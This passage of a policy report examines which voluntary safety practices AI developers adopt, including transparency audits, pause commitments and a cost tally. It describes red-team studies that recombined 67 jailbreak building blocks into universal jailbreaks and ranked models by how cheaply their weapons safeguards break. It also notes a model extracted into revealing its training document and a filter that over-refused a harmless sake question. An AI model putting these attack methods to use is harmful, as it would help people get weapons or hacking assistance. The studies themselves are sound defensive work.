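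A published card may also contain little useful information. Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their tests in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

### What publishing can cost

A defender of the cost claim could argue that these practices only look cheap. Once a company publishes a promise, others can try to hold the company to it. Under California law, for instance, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. The fine is small for such a company, but proof that it broke its word could do more damage.

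A company can reduce this risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the August 2025 version often used "may" where the earlier one had used "would". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research. The next version mentioned only acceleration compared with "historical rates". Whatever the reason for them, changes like these make it harder to show that a company has broken its rules. They also let the company keep its framework in name while having to do less to comply with it.

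Publishing system prompts raises a different worry, because competitors can copy them and attackers can study them. But xAI publishes its prompts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so it apparently sees little value in keeping them secret. Anthropic may value the tool descriptions that it leaves out of its published prompts.

Keeping such text private may not protect it for long either. Anthropic used a document describing Claude's character and values to train Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider extracted the document, which was about 14,000 tokens long, from the model, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. A system prompt is probably easier to extract, because the model receives its full text in every conversation.

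Behaviour specifications can end up in court, as the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows. They also let journalists and customers compare a model's behaviour with what its developer said it wanted. These risks are real, but they do not explain well which developers publish. OpenAI faces many lawsuits but still publishes its specification and lets anyone copy it. DeepSeek and Z.ai probably have less to fear from American courts, but neither has published one.

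A company that publishes its whistleblower policy might have to explain how the policy fits with its other rules. In the institute's survey, Google scored 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail, and 9 for stating that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that employees at Google DeepMind in London object to a clause forbidding them to criticise the company. Many had to sign it to be hired, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. They were unsure whether Google could or would enforce the clause, but one thought it was meant to intimidate people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that the clause lasts for life and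 that Google has said it will ease the terms for new employees.

The policy and the clause could be compatible if the policy creates an exception to the clause. Outsiders cannot check because the policy is private. Publishing it would cost Google very little money, but the company would probably have to state clearly what its staff may say in public.

Much of the cost of disclosure therefore seems to be a loss of control. If that counts as a cost, fewer of the skipped practices are cheap, and the claim that cost decides which practices spread fits this evidence better. But its defenders would then have to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a cost that Google did not, when all three had policies of similar quality. They could answer that publishing costs Google more, but they would need evidence for this other than the fact that Google has not published.

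### How far to trust the audits

Most of these audits count a practice as missing when information about it is missing. This is fine for checking whether a company has published something, but it can make quality scores very misleading. Mistral, for example, averaged 0.5 out of 10 for the whistleblower policy it says it has, because the institute could not see the details. Google's score of 5.6 depended heavily on its survey answers and would probably have been much lower without them.

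Results also depend on which documents the auditors read. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. They gave OpenAI 25%. The institute, which also considered other documents and survey answers, gave xAI's whistleblower policy 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI's 5.4. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but they rank the two companies in opposite order.

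A good policy may also have little effect on how a company behaves. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for prohibiting retaliation against whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One had been a point of contact for an outside organisation investigating a security incident at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

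*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses an OpenAI executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Campaigners for stronger whistleblower protection wrote both articles, and Koch contributed to each. The articles show why it is difficult to judge a policy from its text, since a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, but they do not prove that OpenAI retaliated against anyone.

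Meta obtained an emergency ruling that prevents a former director from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute thought this kind of enforcement undermined Meta's otherwise reasonable whistleblower policy.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A reader who disagrees with the institute about the danger could reasonably give its grades less weight. This objection applies much less to the counts of published documents, because anyone can look for the documents.

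Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights. Its customers can adapt its models and add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, since one indicator is whether developers prevent users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once people have the weights. But releasing weights does not stop Mistral from publishing its whistleblower policy, the prompt for its own chatbot or the safety framework it promised in 2024. Openness does not seem to rule out a good transparency score either. In Wan and colleagues' index, companies with open models were more transparent on average than the others, and one of them, IBM, came first. Mistral's score in that index fell by 37 points in a year, leaving it among the bottom three.

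## Outside tests of how strong the adopted safeguards are

Five developers say they have heightened safeguards against biological misuse. Announcing a filter costs much less than making it hard to break, so as few as one or two of the five could have effective safeguards. Until mid-2026, outsiders had little way to check which ones did.

### Claims that outsiders could not check

The first four developers to announce safeguards, in 2025, published very different amounts of evidence. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined their plans reasonably well and given decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about how its safeguards worked or how effective they were. xAI had filters against chemical weapons, but Grok still answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged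 that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

Claims about protecting model weights were even harder to check. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, but its security standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed it did so because it could not meet the old one. The exclusion matters because an outside hacker can often get in by hacking an employee. xAI gave assurances about its security on the same day that the press reported it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

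Outsiders can test a filter by attacking it through the developer's public service, but they cannot lawfully test security by trying to steal the model's weights. The tests below therefore cover only safeguards against misuse, and developers' security claims remain about as hard to check as in 2025.

Even filters are difficult to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or which developer has better ones. Independent researchers who look for jailbreaks face further obstacles, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They lack a clear safe harbour, each company has its own reporting procedure, and non-disclosure agreements can prevent publication. The companies also judge the severity of the findings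 themselves, and have a reason to play it down.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, published a comparison of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI under nearly identical conditions (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group broke known jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. The software produced 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

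The researchers tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they worked in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted any that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

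An automated grader counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained about half or more of the dangerous details on a prepared list. When the researchers checked the grader against 600 human-labelled answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 24% of the dangerous ones. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably somewhat higher than the published number.

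| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The last column is an estimate of what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's software would spend to find one universal jailbreak. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI could give only a minimum for the other two models, because 1,000 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The estimate includes the developer's charge for using the model, which makes an expensive model look somewhat safer than a cheap one. The counts are not affected by this charge, and they rank the models in the same order.

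FAR.AI's test, which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed and the other two models failed, was fairly easy. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are more powerful but cost more to run. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, discussed the results on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and said he thought a determined expert could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in weeks. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested.

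Google DeepMind objected that the test was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. The objection is fair, since FAR.AI did not check whether the models' answers were correct, and an answer full of errors might not help anyone build a weapon. One study found that jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but later work by Anthropic researchers found that this loss had almost disappeared in newer models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates attacks by how much they add to what the attacker can do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. FAR.AI's dollar figure mostly measures how easy an attack is to find.

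### Biology was the exception

The 2025 announcements were mainly about biology, where the weaker models did much better. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Gemini also resisted biological attacks far better than chemical, nuclear or explosives-related ones.

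FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts towards that figure if it works in just one domain. The automated grader missed about a third of the dangerous answers in biology, more than in any other domain, so the biology results may look better than they should. But this error is too small to explain a fall from ten to zero across successive versions of Grok.

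Gleave gave several reasons for the difference. Every developer started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and a safeguard takes about a year to get ready for customers. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology than in chemistry. International treaties list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive part is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

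A filter against chemical weapons is therefore likely to refuse more legitimate customers than an equally strict filter against biological ones. Hacking is harder still to filter, because malicious code can closely resemble the code in an ordinary driver, and developers earn much of their revenue from programming. Anthropic can be overcautious in biology without losing much business. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. A developer that did the same with ordinary programming questions would soon lose its programming customers.

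Grok 4.5's safeguards were weakest in hacking, where FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak would cost $24. This roughly fits the claim that cost decides which safety practices spread, since protection would then be strongest where it annoys the fewest customers. However, Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to programmers, and their models withstood the hacking attacks too.

### Whether weak safeguards are a choice

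FAR.AI concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that the defences are public and already in use at other companies. It based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this argument. A model meets the first version if none of the listed types of jailbreak, alone or in readily discoverable combinations, can reliably get it to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Any developer could in principle meet the standard by copying its competitors. Meeting it does not make a model secure, because the list leaves out some attacks, including adaptive ones.

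A company that builds a defence shows that it is possible, but other companies still have to pay for their own. Anthropic's papers explain how to design a filter. A rival that follows them must still create thousands of training examples, hire people to attack the filter, and adjust it until it stops refusing harmless requests. It must repeat much of this for each domain and each new kind of attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of such work.

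Time alone does not explain the results well. By the time of the test, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all been running safeguards for 11 or 12 months. OpenAI had prepared for longer before that, which may have helped, but Google very likely could have caught up if it had wanted to. Computing is also unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic's filter now adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

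Davies reports only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering effort. The institute's attackers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful content, which is again consistent with developers having worked hardest on biology.

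The best evidence that companies want different things is that they respond differently to similar findings. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported a serious universal jailbreak, one developer told it the problem was "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar finding as a top priority. FAR.AI has an interest here, since it tests models for developers and argues for outside standards. But the account is plausible, and companies do rank engineering work this way.

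Even so, a choice can depend on cost, because a company decides what goes on its roadmap by comparing the work required with the expected benefit. In terms of the adoption rule, FAR.AI has shown that c is low enough for two developers to accept, but not that the benefit exceeds the cost for the other two.

Their private benefit may really be smaller. An attacker whom Gemini refuses can go to Grok, or download a model and remove its safeguards. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that a developer only has to prevent its model from adding to the help that people can already get from open, stolen or poorly protected models. A company that reasons this way will see little point in having the model that is hardest to break. By the same reasoning, society has a strong interest in improving the weakest safeguards,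 because attackers will end up using the models that have them.

Google could also argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not need the strongest protection, because Google's own tests put the model below the alert threshold. If those tests are right, the chemical results show a gap in Google's safeguards but do not show that Google broke its own rules. xAI has less of an excuse, because it had specifically claimed to filter requests about chemical weapons.

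### Newer models

All four developers have released new models since July. The best recent comparison of Google and OpenAI comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacking AI models. One of its measures is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model tested in November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
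|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These differences grow when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts at chemical misuse would get past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards about 44% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's about 13% of the time. For biological misuse, the figures would be 47% and 25%.

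Google was therefore still behind OpenAI in November, by a factor of about four in chemistry and two in biology. In July, FAR.AI's estimated costs for the two companies' models differed by a factor of at least 50. These figures don't show that the gap has shrunk, because Gray Swan counts single successes, whereas FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain. A modest difference on Gray Swan's measure can produce a very large one on FAR.AI's. Neon is also only one of several Gemini 4 models.

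xAI has better evidence of progress, at least in biology. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company reports that Grok 4.6 did best of all the models tested at refusing disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing routine work. LatchBio, a biology software company, designed and ran the test. It also found no loss of performance on its other biological tests. But recognising a dangerous task in disguise is different from resisting someone who is trying to break the safeguards, so this result does not show how Grok 4.6 would do against FAR.AI's attacks.

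LatchBio also found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself. With the other models it analysed, separate systems around the model did most of the blocking. xAI may therefore have achieved good results in biology mainly through training, with little help from the kind of filter that Anthropic spent so much to develop. Training also costs money, but a developer pays for it once per model, not on every request.

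Grok has also improved on a broader measure. Grok 4.7 came third, behind two Claude models, in the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the security company F5 Labs' ranking of how well models resist attacks in general. The ranking is not specific to weapons, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards discussed here.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched an index on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, giving the refusals more weight. FAR.AI did not measure whether models answer harmless requests, so a model could do very well in its test by refusing almost everything. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with their filters in place, and runs open-weight models without any separate filter, since an attacker would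 do the same.

This makes the index a better guide to whether a safeguard is both strong and tolerable to customers, and so to the drawbacks of making it strong. It is less useful for tracking the gap in weapons safeguards, because the overall score also includes self-harm, child safety and hacking, so a developer could raise it a good deal without improving its chemical filter.

Any of these results may become outdated quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models respond to increasingly dangerous biological questions. The same models' scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as a sign that developers keep adjusting the systems around their models. A developer could tighten its filter the day after a bad result, or loosen it after customer complaints, without announcing the change.

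xAI has probably narrowed the gap in biology. Google still trails OpenAI. Nobody has repeated FAR.AI's chemical, nuclear and explosives tests on the newer Gemini and Grok models in a way that would show whether those weaknesses remain.

### A weaker counterexample

Four rivals followed Anthropic in adopting biology safeguards, which looked like the best counterexample to the claim that cost decides which practices spread. How many effectively followed depends on how many domains the safeguards have to cover. FAR.AI tested three of the four, all but Meta. All three did reasonably well in biology, but only OpenAI matched Anthropic across all five domains.

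This helps a defender of the cost claim, because if only one rival adopted the costly version, the case no longer refutes the strong form of the claim. Biology is also probably the cheapest of these domains to protect, since the dangerous questions are easier to identify and fewer customers ask anything close to them. On this reading, Google and xAI adopted the safeguards they could afford and neglected the more expensive ones.

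But the tests measure how models behave, and nobody outside the companies knows what Google and xAI spent. Google may have spent a great deal on safeguards that turned out to be weak. Cost also doesn't explain why OpenAI paid for protection in chemistry and hacking when Google, with at least as much money, apparently did not. With the biology safeguards, rivals did adopt a practice that most of them expected to be expensive, but this is poor evidence that they will adopt the most expensive version of it.

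## A tally of practices by cost and adoption

A fair test of whether cost decides which safety practices spread must also count the practices that support that claim, including expensive ones that developers dropped or never adopted.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous is probably the most costly one a developer can make. A developer that keeps it while rivals carry on could lose its lead, many of its customers and some of its best staff. Four of the nine companies had made some version of this promise. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped it.

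Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3 of its framework replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own. It can now justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major role.

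OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards in response to what other developers release. The company must disclose the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain stronger than those of the other developers. The framework still lists a halt to development among the measures for its top risk level, Critical. The institute also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own, but it gives fewer details about these two companies.

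One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but it cannot have caused OpenAI's retreat, which came ten months earlier. Stelling and colleagues warn more generally that standards can decline collectively when several companies measure their own risk against their competitors'.

In the commitments that seven of the nine developers signed in Seoul in 2024, companies make a similar promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the limits they have set. Signing cost almost nothing while no model was near those limits. Keeping the promise became more expensive as models improved, and companies then began to loosen their own versions. This is some of the best evidence for the cost claim, because the companies and the promise stayed the same while the expected cost rose.

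The expected benefit may also have fallen, because a company that thinks its rivals will carry on could conclude that pausing alone would make the world little safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. For a practice with a very large competitive loss L, the adoption rule predicts that every company may be willing to join if all the others do, but that none will want to go first.

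### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic acted alone, nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so it had new shareholders to answer to but also plenty of money.

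According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable. If each costs $1 million a year, six weeks of their time costs about $12 million. Delayed revenue could be a much larger cost. If the new model would earn $100 million a month, the company would forgo about $140 million by releasing it six weeks late.

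Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Some campaigners want longer delays. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anthropic's delay probably holds up the whole field by much less than six weeks, because its rivals carry on. But the extra work on security and alignment could still make its next model safer.

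No rival is known to have delayed a training run in response to Anthropic's announcement, although it was only five days old on 5 December. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but echoing the call costs much less than delaying a model.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also describes a standing rule that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. This tally includes the rule but not the delay, because a single delay is not a practice. The rule is too new to count for or against the claim that cost decides which practices spread. If rivals adopt it, that would be good evidence against the claim, because a two-week wait could be expensive for a company whose models do much of its research.

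### Trials and reviews that no developer reported

A controlled trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people cause harm. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do at a task such as a laboratory procedure. By June 2026, none of the nine developers had reported such a trial for its flagship model.

Some had run such trials for earlier models. Anthropic ran two with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, it asked people with doctoral-level expertise to work out how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. For the next version, Opus 4.7, it relied on expert testers and automated tests. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated that trial and paid part of the cost.

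A laboratory trial can take months, and a developer may release its next model before the results are ready. That is a good reason to run trials only occasionally, but it means the models people are using have not been through one. Google does run controlled experiments with people on another danger, testing how well Gemini could change participants' beliefs compared with non-AI material. So the company has the staff and procedures for human experiments, and the main obstacle to weapons trials is probably the time and difficulty of the laboratory work.

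None of the nine reported an independent review of its own safety tests either. In its framework, Anthropic now promises an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its tests were sound.

Cost is a weaker explanation for why companies avoid outside reviews. A review needs a few experts and access to internal data, and it can take place after a model's release. A critical reviewer could publicly contradict the company's claim that its model is safe, and most companies would rather avoid that.

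### Cheap practices that spread

Joint pledges are the clearest example of a cheap practice that spread. Besides the Seoul commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what kind.

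Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed reports under the G7's voluntary transparency scheme, which publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance. Meta, xAI and Mistral could have filed reports but did not.

Statements are especially easy to make when they refer to the future. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter in which employees of leading developers called for the ability to slow development. OpenAI responded supportively, saying that the world would need to do this "at some point in the future".

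In October 2025 a broad coalition called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Signing cost nothing, but of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive signed. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. The ban itself would have been extremely expensive for the companies.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have also spread fairly widely, with five of the nine developers running one. Google's is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, with more for a well-written report. xAI offers the same maximum, but only for ordinary security flaws, not for problems with how its models behave. Meta pays between $500 and $30,000 for privacy and security flaws, including tricks that make a model reveal its training data. The institute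 lists catastrophic risks as also covered by Meta's scheme in its summary, but not in its more detailed description.

Four developers pay for reports of flaws in the models themselves, if xAI's scheme does not count. Even 100 awards at Anthropic's maximum of $35,000 would cost $3.5 million, or about 1.5% of what the original biology filter would cost the hypothetical developer with a $1 billion computing bill. AI developers also already knew how to run bug bounties because software companies have used them for years, an advantage Rogers would call compatibility.

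### Fifteen practices sorted by cost

The table below combines these cases with those from the earlier sections. The cost tiers are this report's judgement, because developers seldom publish what their practices cost. A low-cost practice needs a few people for a few weeks and does not affect the product. A medium-cost practice needs a specialist team, or outsiders whose findings the company cannot control. A high-cost practice needs a lot of computing power, can delay work for months, or puts sales at risk.

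| Practice | Cost and reason | Adopters by June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the Seoul commitments | Low: a signature | All but Alibaba and DeepSeek | 7 of 9 |
| Agreement to share threat information | Low: narrow and confidential | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 of 6 |
| Publishing a safety framework | Low: staff time, flexible promises | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 of 9 |
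| Filing a G7 report | Low: one questionnaire | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 of 6 |
| Bug bounty that covers the model | Low: small awards, staff to read reports | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 of 9 |
| Publishing a whistleblower policy | Low: a web page | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 of 9 |
| Publishing system prompts | Low: a web page and updates | Anthropic, xAI | 2 of 9 |
| Publishing a behaviour specification | Low: staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 of 9 |
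| Publishing tests of dangerous capabilities | Medium: experts and test environments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 of 9 |
| Outside testing before release | Medium: weeks of access, possible bad results | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 of 9 |
| Watermarking text | Medium: research, a detector, possible complaints | Google DeepMind | 1 of 6 |
| Independent review of safety tests | Medium: access to internal data, possible criticism | None | 0 of 9 |
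| Heightened biology safeguards | High: computing and refused requests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 of 6 |
| Controlled trials for the flagship model | High: months of laboratory work | None | 0 of 9 |
| Unconditional promise to pause | High: could cost the company its lead | None | 0 of 9 |

Watermarking text means steering a model's word choices into a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. Google does this and lets approved journalists and researchers use its detector. OpenAI also developed a method but held it back because people could tamper with the text and because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers.

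Fewer developers are eligible for four of the practices. Three exclude Chinese companies, each for a different reason. China is not in the G7, its law already requires companies to label AI-generated text, and Chinese companies are unlikely partners in an agreement about threats to national security. The fourth practice, biology safeguards, excludes the three developers that release the weights of their best models.

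The tally leaves out several practices. Security for model weights would probably belong in the high-cost tier, but outsiders cannot tell which developers have it. Restricting access to models that can hack is also expensive, but few developers are known to have such a model. Signing the EU's code of practice is not quite voluntary, because the code is a way of complying with a law. The tally also omits any practice so expensive that nobody has seriously proposed it, and that omission could make cost look less important than it is.

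### How closely adoption follows cost

Developers adopted low-cost practices in 44% of possible cases, medium-cost ones in 30% and high-cost ones in 21%, which is the order the weak form of the cost claim predicts. A rank correlation measures how consistently this pattern holds across practices.

If the cost claim is right, a larger share of eligible developers should have adopted the cheaper of any two practices from different tiers. The Seoul commitments and system prompts are both cheaper than outside testing, which 4 of 9 developers adopted. The Seoul commitments fit the prediction, with 7 of 9, but system prompts contradict it, with 2 of 9. The eight low-cost, four medium-cost and three high-cost practices form 68 such pairs.

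| Tiers compared | Pairs | Cheaper practice ahead | Costlier practice ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 32 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Low and high | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium and high | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 68 | 44 | 20 | 4 |

The correlation is the number of pairs in which the costlier practice is ahead, minus the number in which the cheaper one is ahead, divided by all the pairs:

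(20 − 44) / 68 = −0.35

Statisticians call this version Somers' D. It would be −1 if the cheaper practice always had the higher adoption rate, +1 if the costlier one always did, and 0 if each did equally often. So adoption tends to fall as cost rises, but with many exceptions. The biology safeguards account for 12 of the 20 pairs in which the costlier practice has the higher rate, because they have a higher rate than all 12 cheaper practices. Most of the other eight pairs involve the three documents that only two developers publish.

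A correlation this strong could easily be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the 15 adoption rates among the practices would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about one time in five.

It also depends on a few doubtful judgements. The biology safeguards could belong in the medium tier, since a two-stage filter may have added only a few percent to computing costs. A behaviour specification could belong there too, because a company without one must first do the policy work. If both are moved there, the cheaper practice is ahead in 49 pairs and behind in 13, and the correlation strengthens to (13 − 49) / 68 = −0.53.

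Someone who doubts the cost claim could move two other practices instead. A controlled trial probably costs less than a year of filtering, so it might be a medium-cost practice. A safety framework might be one too, since writing it commits a company to later tests and safeguards. If these two move to the medium tier and the others return to their original tiers, the counts are 39 and 26, and the correlation weakens to (26 − 39) / 68 = −0.19.

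The adoption counts are also debatable. Crediting Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the trials of their earlier models would change the original −0.35 to −0.26. All of these figures are negative, which mildly supports the weak form of the claim. But two reasonable changes can make the relationship look either fairly strong or almost absent.

### Differences between developers

The same record looks very different when the adoptions are added up by company.

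| Developer | Practices adopted | Practices it was eligible for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| Meta | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| xAI | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Z.ai | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1 | 14 | 7% |
| Alibaba | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 11 | 0% |

Five American companies made 42 of the 44 adoptions. The only thing Z.ai and Mistral did was sign the Seoul commitments.

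One way to compare the influence of the developer with that of the practice is to predict all 123 decisions, counting adoption as 1 and non-adoption as 0. Developers adopted 36% of the time, so with no other information the best guess for every decision is 0.36, and the squared errors add up to 28.3. Using each developer's own adoption rate instead reduces the total error, and the size of that reduction measures how much the developer explains.

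| What the guesser knows | Error, all nine developers | Error, the five American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate | 28.3 | 18.5 |
| Each developer's rate | 18.8 (34% lower) | 16.9 (8% lower) |
| Each practice's rate | 19.6 (31% lower) | 8.0 (57% lower) |
| Each cost tier's rate | 27.2 (4% lower) | 17.1 (7% lower) |

Across all nine companies, knowing the developer helps predict whether it adopted a practice about as much as knowing the practice does, but knowing only the practice's cost tier hardly helps.

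Most of the difference between developers is the gap between the five American companies and the other four. Among the five, adoption depends far more on the practice than on the company, since all five have adopted four of the practices and none has adopted three others. Cost explains little of this. The four include a signature and an expensive filter, and the three include a review that would cost much less than the filter.

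The same practice may be a heavier burden for a small company, as Leike's estimate for GPT-3 suggested. This could help explain Mistral's record, but not that of Alibaba, a very large company that had adopted none of the 12 practices open to it. The audits may also miss things that the Chinese companies do privately or report only to their own government.

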